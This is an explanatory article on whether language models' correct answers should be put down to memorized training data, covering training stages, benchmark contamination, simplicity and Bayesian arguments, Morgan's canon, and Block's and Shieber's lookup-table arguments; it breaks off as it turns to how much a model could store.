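# Memorization as the default explanation of what language models can do

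## What it means to say that a model saw the answer in training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and the best of them solve competition mathematics, write software and pass professional exams. Developers train them on trillions of words from websites, books and articles. So when a model gets a hard question right, the obvious suspicion is that the question and its answer were somewhere in that text. The memorization default is the rule of attributing a model's success to stored training data until something rules that out.

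Whether memorization is a good default explanation depends on what "it saw the answer" means, and people use the phrase to make several quite different claims. Telling these claims apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next: P(token *i* | token 1, …, token *i* − 1). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". The training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next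 token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. After billions of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any kind of text.

To say that a model "saw" a text in training means that the text was in the corpus (the whole body of training text) and that the model's weights changed a little in response. After training, only the weights remain, and the model has no copy of the corpus to consult when it answers. How much of a text anyone could later recover varies a great deal and depends heavily on how often the corpus repeats it. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, that models memorize less of their training text when developers first delete duplicate passages.

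The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, which shows the scale involved. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then go through a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens that the developers picked to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. The midtraining text already includes instructions and step-by-step reasoning.

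Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. Preference tuning then uses pairs of better and worse answers to push the model towards the better kind. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, in which a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) supplies the reward.

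Answers to mathematics problems are simple to check. The model writes out an attempt, and a small program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The training algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none scores above or below the average, and the Olmo developers drop that problem from the batch.

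The checker compares only the answers, so an attempt that recalls the answer from pretraining earns the same reward of 1 as an attempt that works it out, and reinforcement learning can strengthen either. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the midtraining data already contains the test, rewards unrelated to correctness can be as effective as true ones.

### Why outsiders cannot just look it up

Anyone could search a published corpus for the question, but most leading developers do not publish theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found training data among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the indicators and the list of companies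 also changed.

Developers usually give commercial reasons for not disclosing their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, a legal commentary, describes the choice and processing of training data as a proprietary model's "secret recipe", which competitors could use to copy the model. Legal risk is probably another reason. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

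That requirement has produced limited disclosure. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page now counts 80, many of them vague or incomplete. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers types and quantities of data. But the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and even a carefully prepared one would not show whether a particular arithmetic problem was in the corpus. For most models, then, the claim that the model saw the answer is a guess that outsiders have to test indirectly.

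### Five claims about one word problem

Take a problem of the kind found in any grade-school workbook:

*A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Each loaf costs 3 dollars. How much money does the baker take that day?*

The baker sells 14 + 28 = 42 loaves and takes in 126 dollars. If a model answers 126, at least five things could be true of its training.

**The model stored this text.** The training corpus contained the problem and its solution, and the model stored them and can reproduce them word for word. This is called verbatim memorization. A model that relied only on this would succeed on these exact words and fail elsewhere. If the price were changed to 4 dollars, for example, it might still answer 126, when the right answer is 168.

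**The model stored a reworded copy.** The corpus held a problem about a florist who sells 14 bouquets before lunch and double that number afterwards, at 3 dollars a bouquet. A search for the baker problem's text would find nothing, but the model could still recall the answer from the florist problem. This is plausible, since Gan and colleagues describe a "mosaic memory", in which models piece together memories from training passages that only partly overlap. A model that relied on the florist problem would still answer correctly if the wording changed, but would fail if the numbers did.

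**The model saw many problems with the same template.** Somebody sells *N* items, then *k* times as many, at *p* dollars each, and the answer is always *N*(1 + *k*)*p*. A model that has picked up this pattern gets new numbers right. If a baker sells 17 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at 4 dollars each, it answers 204 dollars. It fails when the structure changes, for instance when the total is given and the question is how many loaves she sold in the morning. If she took in 180 dollars at 3 dollars a loaf, again selling twice as many in the afternoon, the answer is 20, but finding it requires solving the formula for *N*.

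Developers often create this kind of exposure on purpose. The post-training recipe in *OLMo-Detect* uses the training portion of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, for reinforcement learning. Testing such a model on the GSM8K test set is not cheating, even though the model was trained on problems of the same style.

**The model saw the method used elsewhere.** Doubling, adding and multiplying by a unit price appear in textbooks, invoices and computer code, even if the corpus had no problem structured like the baker's. A model that can combine these steps should also be able to answer the reversed question. It should make more errors when a problem has more steps or larger numbers, but unfamiliar wording should mostly not cause trouble.

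**The model saw nothing relevant.** This is almost certainly false for grade-school arithmetic and a corpus drawn from the web. It is still useful as a limiting case, since success here could not come from stored material. But requiring it before crediting a model with real ability would also deny that ability to schoolchildren, who were taught arithmetic.

The table sets out what each claim predicts if it is the whole story.

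| What training supplied | Original problem | New wording, same numbers | New numbers | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This text | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| A reworded copy | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| The template | right | right | right | wrong |
| The method | right | right | right | right, with slips on harder cases |
| Nothing relevant | no success from storage | no success from storage | no success from storage | no success from storage |

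"It saw this in training" is true if the training corpus contained the exact text of the problem, a reworded copy, a template for it or the method for solving it. The claim therefore covers both a model that would fail if the price of a loaf in the problem changed and a model that would pass most of a school arithmetic course. People who say this to dismiss a result usually mean that the model saw the text or a reworded copy, but the evidence often shows only that it saw the template or the method.

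These cases are also simplified, because real corpora mix them. A corpus that contains the baker's problem will almost certainly also contain similar problems and the arithmetic behind them. Finding the problem there proves that the model was exposed to it, but does not show whether the model's answer depended on it. *SoK*, a survey of memorization in language models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), points out that a correct answer to a factual question does not reveal whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way there. For example, if a corpus states that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, a model can correctly answer that A studies at X even though no document states this.

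The same survey describes a way to distinguish the two, which is to train a second model on the same data with one record removed and test whether it can still supply the missing information. If it cannot, the first model's success was probably due to memorization of that record. For the baker's problem, this would mean deleting the page and training again. Doing this at full scale is hardly practical for a single question, because training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Most of the evidence about large models comes from substitute methods that need less computation.

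### Where memorization stops

Generalization means correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. By this definition, a model that knows only the florist's problem and correctly answers the baker's has generalized, though only slightly. Hartmann and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between memorization and generalization. They define memorization roughly as learning that involves little generalization, and treat it as a matter of degree. In their account, repeating a fact from the corpus takes no generalization, imitating a person's style takes some, and writing a new story takes a lot.

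Their list of what a model can memorize is also longer than many people would expect, and includes ideas and algorithms as well as verbatim text and facts. By this usage, a model that has learned to multiply has memorized something, and even the method in the baker's example counts as memorization. This is a reasonable way to talk, but it makes the memorization default a much weaker claim. A pupil who has memorized the procedure for long division still has to carry it out, and can correctly solve divisions that appear in no book.

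Data contamination occurs when training data contains test items or equivalent material. If the baker's problem is on the test, both its text and the florist's version count. It is less clear whether practice problems with different numbers do. Millière and Buckner speak of test items "or similar content", and the amount of contamination found depends heavily on how similar the content has to be.

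The training cutoff is the date after which no material entered a model's training data. A question written after the cutoff cannot have been in that data word for word, but a differently worded version, its template or the method for solving it may have been there for years. Training has several stages, so the relevant date is the end of the last one, which can be well after pretraining ends.

### Scores and abilities

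Cognitive science has long distinguished performance, which is how a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence, though further facts can defeat that evidence. They say a model's score can exceed its ability because of contamination or because of a shallow regularity, a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answer. For example, if most of a collection's problems with the word "twice" have the same solution steps, a model can score well by reacting to the word.

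A model may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, much as a pupil who can do the arithmetic may misread the instructions. So a wrong answer to the reversed question is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but further evidence may show that the failure had another cause.

How competent a model needs to be depends on what people want from it. A model that has mastered the template can do the job for a shop that needs totals for sales like the baker's, but mastering the template falls well short of mathematical reasoning. Some disputes about whether a model "really" solved a problem arise because people want different things from the model, and searching the corpus further won't settle them.

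### Who presses the memorization reading, and who resists it

Two slogans have popularised the sceptical view. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to what they mean. People often use the phrase to accuse models of rote copying, but Millière and Buckner point out that the paper was chiefly concerned with linguistic meaning. The writer Ted Chiang supplied the other slogan, a "blurry JPEG" of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail, so the viewer sees an approximation of the original. Applied to language models, the comparison suggests something close to the reworded copy, in which the gist of stored text comes back in different words.

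Other critics question models' ability to reason. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati holds that models work by approximate retrieval, assembling outputs from stored material that resembles the prompt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues that they perform well on problems close to their training examples but unreliably on those further away. On that view, the model in the baker's case would have the template but no dependable grasp of the method.

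The philosophers Millière and Buckner accept that models store some training text verbatim, but cite evidence that models also produce text found nowhere in their training data. They object to the step from "trained to predict the next token" to "only predicts tokens", which they call the redescription fallacy. They argue that it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. They take seriously the narrower charge that models succeed mainly on familiar kinds of task, and want controlled experiments and studies of the models' inner workings to decide it.

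In *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen questions whether the two compete, since a model may store odd individual examples and still learn the general pattern. He grants that models often give the memorized answer to a famous brainteaser after someone has made it much simpler, which is one of the critics' best cases. But he suggests these failures may be limited to questions that sound like the famous one, while the critics take them as a sign of how models work everywhere.

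## Why memorization is taken as the starting assumption

Critics who explain a model's success by memorization have rarely found the question in its training data. They assume memorization and ask the other side for evidence against it. The philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out their reasoning before replying to it. They reason that a model trained on billions of sentences stores the answers to a great many questions and extends them to new prompts with shallow rules of thumb, so we don't need to suppose that it reasons.

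Defenders of the memorization default argue that memorization is the simpler explanation, that the training corpus is so large that the model probably saw the question, and that crediting a machine with an ability it lacks is a worse mistake than overlooking one it has. These arguments support different rules, some much weaker than the default.

### The argument from simplicity

The simplicity argument has a long history in the study of animals. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one is enough, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Many psychologists read it as a preference for simpler explanations, but the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the canon and simplicity can conflict. As Halina explains in *Morgan's Canon* (2026), the account of chimpanzees that needs the fewest evolutionary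 changes may credit them with more mental processes.

Morgan's own argument was about evolution. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025), he assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, the higher faculty brings no advantage if the lower one already produces the behaviour.

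Pretraining keeps supplying text that a language model has not yet stored, and learning a method helps the model predict it. This weakens a similar argument one could make about language models, that a network that already recalls the answers gains nothing by learning a method, because training adjusts the weights only to improve prediction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also cites a direct counterexample from an experiment on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network first memorized its training examples, then learned a general algorithm, and finally lost what it had memorized.

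### What "simpler" measures

Whether recall is the simpler explanation depends on how one defines simplicity. In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris lists nine definitions that psychologists apply to animal minds, and several of them contradict each other.

Recall alone is the simpler explanation of what a model can do, if we count the kinds of process involved. Every large model stores some text, so recall is already one kind of process, and claiming that the model also calculates adds a second.

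Explaining correct answers by recall can easily require more assumptions about the past than explaining them by skill. Recall requires assuming that the question or something equivalent was in the corpus. That is one assumption for one word problem, but up to a thousand for a thousand varied problems, whereas a single assumption about skill could cover them all. Fitzpatrick makes the same point about animals in *Against Morgan's Canon*, arguing that an explanation by simple association may need more assumptions about what the animal has already experienced.

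A third measure is description length, the length of the shortest set of instructions that would reproduce the behaviour. Suppose a model correctly answers every version of the baker's problem with 1 to 100 loaves sold in the morning, two to five times as many in the afternoon, and a whole-dollar price of up to 20 dollars. There are 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 such problems. The largest answer is 12,000, so each answer takes 14 binary digits to write down, and a list of all of them takes 112,000. If we allow 1,000 binary digits for the formula *N*(1 + *k*)*p*, including instructions for adding and multiplying, the formula is shorter than the list once there are at least 72 problems. For all 8,000, the list is 112 times as long as the formula.

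Mistakes change this only a little. If the model gets 400 of the problems wrong, we can describe it by the formula plus a list of exceptions. Each exception takes 13 digits to identify the problem and 14 to give the wrong answer, so the formula and exceptions together take 11,800 digits, still about a tenth of the full list.

If a model stores only a few examples and adapts them to new numbers, the total length must also include whatever adapts them correctly, because that part does the same calculation as the formula. But for arbitrary facts, such as the capital cities of the world, recall is the simpler explanation of a model's answers, because no formula produces them and a list is the shortest description of what the model knows.

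Different measures of simplicity can also favour different sides of the same dispute. The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. Sceptics can explain each experiment by something the chimpanzees learned about visible behaviour, but they need a different explanation each time. Their opponents need only one process, though it may be more complex than any of the sceptics' explanations.

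An explanation can also be too complicated because it fits anything that might happen. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues distinguish having few components from allowing few patterns of data. "It saw that one in training" allows too many patterns when nobody can inspect the corpus, because any success can be explained by saying the item was there and any failure by saying it wasn't. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) proposes specifying which aspect of a model's output a mechanism predicts and how much of the output that prediction covers. Anyone who claims memorization should therefore say in advance which questions the model will get wrong.

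Claims that a model has a skill must also be open to refutation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and have no direct access to its letters. They are probably right, but someone who finds a new excuse for every failure makes the skill hypothesis as hard to refute as the memorization hypothesis.

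### How likely the model is to have seen the question

The base-rate argument is that developers train models on trillions of tokens, so a question that has been on the web for years was probably in the corpus in some form, whether or not anyone can show it. This argument does not depend on any view about simplicity.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, are a good example. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to work out what the character believes is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, matched human performance on false-belief tasks. The tasks came from earlier publications, and critics objected that GPT-4 had probably trained on them. Other researchers then wrote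 new tasks. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task in one new set, and did about as well as six-year-old children on a second set, which had 40 false-belief tasks.

The critics were right to ask for new tasks, since the earlier result probably overstated the model's ability. But GPT-4's performance did not collapse on the new tasks, as it should have if the model had only been reciting. Even if a model probably saw a question in training, we can't conclude that it probably answered from memory. Where researchers have measured how much of a test appears in a corpus, their figure should replace the guess about whether the model saw the questions, but it leaves open whether the model answered from memory.

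Some defenders of Morgan's canon use a different base rate, arguing that simple learning is widespread among animals and so is the likelier explanation in any given case. Fitzpatrick replies that the odds depend on the species. Reasoning about one's own thoughts is probably beyond a fruit fly but much more likely in a chimpanzee. With language models, the odds likewise depend on the model and the task. Recall is a likely explanation when a small model names the author of a famous poem, but less so when a large model adds two arbitrary six-digit numbers.

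Base rates of this kind can also be circular. Voudouris describes the objection that simple learning looks widespread partly because researchers have assumed it wherever it could explain the behaviour. Similarly, if critics attribute every ambiguous success to memorization, memorization will look common, which will seem to justify assuming it in the next case.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on whether a model saw the test items in training. One hypothesis is that the model only recalls, so it gets 90% of the items it saw right and 5% of the rest. The other is that it has the skill but applies it imperfectly, so it gets 70% right whether it saw the items or not. After seeing a result, we use Bayes' rule to update the odds between the two hypotheses, multiplying them by the ratio of the result's probability under the first hypothesis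 to its probability under the second.

Suppose the model correctly answers an item that was certainly in its training data. A correct answer had a 90% probability under the recall hypothesis and a 70% probability under the skill hypothesis, so it is weak evidence for recall, favouring it by 9 to 7. Someone who started at even odds would now give recall a 56% probability. If the item was certainly new, the probabilities are 5% under recall and 70% under skill, so a correct answer favours skill by 14 to 1 and moves even odds to a 93% probability of skill.

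Usually nobody knows whether the model saw an item. If the chance that it did is *q*, a recall-only model answers correctly with probability 0.05 + 0.85*q*, which is higher than 0.7 only when *q* is above about 0.76. On these figures, a correct answer favours skill over recall whenever *q* is below that threshold, even though the model may well have seen the question.

The evidence for skill is also weaker if a test item may not be new. If there is a 10% chance that the corpus contained a reworded copy of the item, a recall-only model gets it right 13.5% of the time, and the evidence for skill falls from 14:1 to about 5:1.

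The table adds a model that has both abilities: it recalls what it saw and uses the skill on everything else.

| | Recall only | Skill only | Recall and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on seen items | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Correct on new items | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| Score if the model saw 95% of the test | 86% | 70% | 89% |
| Score if the model saw 5% of the test | 9% | 70% | 71% |

The recall-only model beats the skill-only model by 16 points on the first test and trails it by about 61 on the second. A high score on a test the model has mostly seen is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

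Most real models probably belong in the last column. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms" that operate in parallel. It describes an experiment in which removing one class of components suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning. In this example, a mixed model has exactly the same success rate on seen items as a recall-only model, so correct answers to old questions can't distinguish the two, no matter how many there are.

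The memorization reading says that the model recalls and also that it lacks the skill. "The model recalls" must be at least as probable as "the model recalls and has the skill", since the second claim includes the first, but this does not favor the memorization reading, which adds a claim of its own. Voudouris reports this point from the debate about animals. The comparison should be between P(recall and skill) and P(recall and no skill), and logic alone does not settle which is larger. The encyclopedia entry on Ockham's razor distinguishes a "razor of silence", which leaves a claim out of the explanation and takes no view on it, from a "razor of denial", which rejects the claim. When recall is enough to explain a success, we have good reason to leave skill out of the explanation, but we need further evidence to deny it.

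A strong starting assumption can determine the conclusion almost by itself when there are no new items to test with, but it matters less when there are. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favor of recall over skill needs only two independent successes on items that are certainly new to end up at about 2 to 1 in favor of skill.

### The cost of error and the burden of proof

People readily attribute minds to things that talk, and Halina discusses a reading of Morgan's canon as a guard against that tendency. Such a guard may be more justified for language models than for animals. We usually infer understanding from a person's correct answers partly because nobody can memorize a library. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* stresses that models can store an immense number of simple mechanisms, so behaviour that would justify crediting a person with understanding may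 not justify it for a model.

Assuming memorization can also be a precaution against relying on a model that lacks a skill. Suppose a firm loses nine times as much by relying on a model that lacks the skill as by turning down one that has it. The firm should then rely on the model only if it thinks the probability of skill is above 90%. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but it does not make recall more probable. But if a laboratory is checking whether a model can break into computer systems, dismissing a real ability as recall could be the more harmful mistake.

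Fitzpatrick distinguishes several rules that people call Morgan's canon. Under one, researchers should accept the lower of two explanations whenever the evidence fits both. Under a weaker one, they should only hold off from accepting the higher explanation. The memorization default is a rule of the first kind, since researchers who follow it attribute success to stored data until something rules that out. Fitzpatrick objects that followers of this kind of rule draw a conclusion from evidence that fits both explanations, when they could remain undecided.

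He thinks even the weaker rule is one-sided. Its defenders say it makes researchers work harder on their experiments, but it does this only to those who favour higher explanations. For much of the twentieth century, he notes, psychologists assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, and they too needed better evidence. He proposes that researchers endorse an explanation, high or low, only when the evidence supports it better than the alternatives.

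Defenders of the memorization default can reply that language models, unlike animals, have developers who choose the training data, usually keep it private and benefit from high scores. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders rarely find proof of contamination. Treating a test as clean until someone proves otherwise would therefore reward secrecy. This is a strong argument for making developers show that their tests are clean, and for giving little weight to scores when they can't, but it does not show that the model got its answers from memory.

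Anyone who invokes contamination should also say what would rule it out. Grzankowski and colleagues ask how new a task has to be. If a false-belief story with different names still counts as contaminated, the test may need a new scenario, but they call the exact threshold "murky". Critics who keep raising contamination after each success have made memorization a default explanation that no experiment could overturn.

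### The argument from next-token prediction

Some critics argue that because a language model is trained to predict tokens, it can only repeat or recombine what it has stored. This is the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating a system's training goal as a full account of what it does. Millière and Buckner add that the argument overlooks post-training, which optimizes models for goals other than predicting the next token of a corpus.

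Grzankowski and colleagues use examples to show why the inference fails. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A network could lower its prediction error on such texts by storing them or by learning to reason, and we cannot determine which it did from the training objective alone. Keller and Eisenmann add an analogy with evolution, where the simple goals of surviving and reproducing led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce complicated abilities, but not that it has done so in any particular model.

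Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a rival explanation debunks a claim of skill only if accepting one means rejecting the other and the rival is better. Pointing out that a model was trained on many reasoning problems often doesn't rule out that it can reason, because that training may be how it learned to. When two explanations do conflict, the simpler one is better only if all else is equal, and often it isn't. For example, the claim that a model has theory of mind predicts success on other tasks that require it, while the claim that it predicts tokens is consistent with anything the model does.

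Defenders can accept all this and make their claim more specific. "The model answered 126 because it had stored this problem" does compete with "the model answered 126 because it multiplied 42 by 3", at least as an explanation of that one answer. If the stored-problem explanation is right, the model should also fail when the price changes. The redescription fallacy does not apply to a claim this specific, which has to be tested.

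### Whether to have a default at all

Voudouris would use simplicity to suggest hypotheses but not to choose between them. One of his examples is the ability of jays and other members of the crow family to find food they have hidden, which many researchers took as evidence that the birds relive past events. Brea and colleagues looked for a simpler account and built a model based on associative learning, with no replay of past events. Both this model and their model with replay explained the results of 28 experiments. The search for a simpler account had produced a serious alternative, but choosing between the two models would take experiments for which they predict different results.

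The assumption of memorization is useful in the same way. It prompts researchers to search the training corpus, change the numbers in problems or write new ones, which they might not do if they took every success at face value.

Defenders can answer that an investigation has to start somewhere, and a comparison from Dubova and colleagues helps decide where. It is sensible to assume that a new, untested drug has no benefit until a trial shows one, but it would be odd to start by assuming that aspirin, whose effects on the body are well established, has no side effects. By the same reasoning, recall is a fair starting assumption when a model first succeeds on an old public test, but a poor one for the next arithmetic problem given to a model that has already solved hundreds of new ones of the same kind.

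## Lookup-table thought experiments and the limits of storage

The strictest version of the memorization default is the view that a language model is a lookup table, a list that pairs each input with its output so that a machine can fetch answers without computing them. Decades before large language models existed, philosophers debated whether such a machine could pass for an intelligent one, and they later asked how big it would have to be.

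The argument grew out of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that a designer could in principle give a machine "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli" (quoted in Shieber, 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). They thought such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense.

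### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block developed this remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He begins with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A very large team of programmers keeps only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They record the surviving strings on tape.

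The machine is very simple. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. If the judge asks about the baker who sells 14 loaves in the morning, the programmers have already written down what Aunt Bertha would say, which might be "126 dollars" or a complaint about having to do arithmetic.

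In a second version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree. Everything the judge could say at a given point gets its own branch, with one prepared reply. This avoids storing the same opening in many different strings, but Block considers this version no more intelligent than the first.

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine has that capacity for an hour, and he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, Martians with mental machinery very different from ours could still be intelligent, provided their machinery isn't as crude as a search through a list.

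Block also gives an example that needs no exotic technology. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Anyone watching only one game would think Jones was brilliant. Block takes this to show that we already treat good performance as evidence that can mislead.

### Where critics think the argument goes wrong

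In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he argues that this is because its linguistic behaviour is deficient and that its inner processes are irrelevant. On his view, the example therefore supports a version of the behaviourism it was supposed to refute.

Someone who takes this view could point to two limits on the machine's behaviour. It can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished, and it can't reply once the hour is over. Block anticipated both complaints, answering that the programmers could imitate a castaway who hasn't heard any news for 25 years, and that people can't talk forever either. These answers are fair if the question is whether a person could have the same limits, but less convincing if the judge may keep testing, because the machine's limits come from where the list ends, whereas an intelligent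 castaway could be told the news and discuss it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the assumption that a lookup table must be unintelligent. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. If it runs for no more than an hour, it can pass through only a finite number of states, so its possible behaviour forms a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might type. A mechanical procedure could work out every branch in advance and store the results in a table. The table would behave exactly like the original program, and McDermott regards it as an optimized, shorter-lived version of it. Anyone who would credit the program with beliefs should therefore be willing to credit the table with them too.

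McDermott wants a table with no human authors because, if actors wrote all of Aunt Bertha's lines, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay, which is cheating in a test of machines. Block thinks the table's origin makes no difference. He says a machine thrown together by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

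The disagreement is about whether work done in advance counts as the machine's own thinking. Suppose a program calculates the takings for 8,000 versions of the baker's problem and prints them in a booklet. A clerk who reads out the right line is giving an answer that the program calculated. McDermott would say that it is a mistake to look only at the clerk. But the clerk's position is the one that matters for the memorization default, because critics want to know whether a model could answer a version that isn't in the booklet.

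### The size of the table

Block knew his machine would be absurdly large. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

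He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could ever build it. But the example can't show how likely it is that a real model works by looking up its answers in a table, only that a table could conceivably produce the same answers.

Block also suggests that a smaller set of trees, combined with some conversational tricks, might do as well as an ordinary person, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott thinks this badly underestimates the problem. Even when he limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common English words, he gets roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. The tree for an hour-long conversation has more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes.

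Shortcuts can shrink the table a little. For example, the judge might say "My name is Pradeep" and later ask the machine to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge could have given. A program that copies the name into a memory slot needs only one set, but it has begun to process what the judge says. McDermott argues that anyone who added enough shortcuts to fit the program into the real world would be doing artificial intelligence research, and would no longer have the trivial program that made Block's example persuasive.

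### Shieber's time limit

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, then asks how long a conversation a physically possible table could handle. Every extra bit (binary digit) of information in the judge's messages doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so a machine that stores *S* bits can handle only about log₂ *S* bits of conversation.

Shieber takes 10¹²⁰ bits as a reasonable upper bound on the information capacity of the universe and generously rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670, so a lookup table of that size could cover only conversations with up to about 670 bits of information. Written English carries roughly one bit per character, so the limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute.

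Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the figure. If every smallest meaningful volume of space in the universe held one bit, the limit would be about 37 seconds of conversation, and making the universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross a table that big, so it would be useless in conversation. Accounting for the speed of light lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, and a stricter physical bound on storage lowers it to 18. At a more realistic storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit for a machine one mile in radius is less than six seconds.

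As Shieber says, these numbers don't affect Block's conceptual point. But they do strengthen the evidence from a conversation. If a machine converses sensibly for an hour, and can do so again on any subjects the judge picks, we can be practically certain that it isn't reading from a complete table.

The condition about the judge's choice of subjects is essential. Shieber models the Turing test on interactive proofs, a computer science technique in which a questioner uses random challenges to become almost certain that a claim is true. By his formula, if a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, the chance that it handles more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly drawn sequences is about 1 in 10²⁷. But if the designer knows the 1,000 sequences beforehand, the machine needs very little storage, only enough for those sequences.

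### How much a language model could store

Block's example gives critics of language models a legitimate reason to suspect that a model looked up its correct answers. The same reasoning applies to people, but Block rejected the idea that they might be lookup tables. He thought it absurd to suppose that someone had recorded his readers' objections in their brains in advance, and he cited experiments in cognitive psychology as further evidence. For language models, we can also check whether the model has enough storage to hold the answers.

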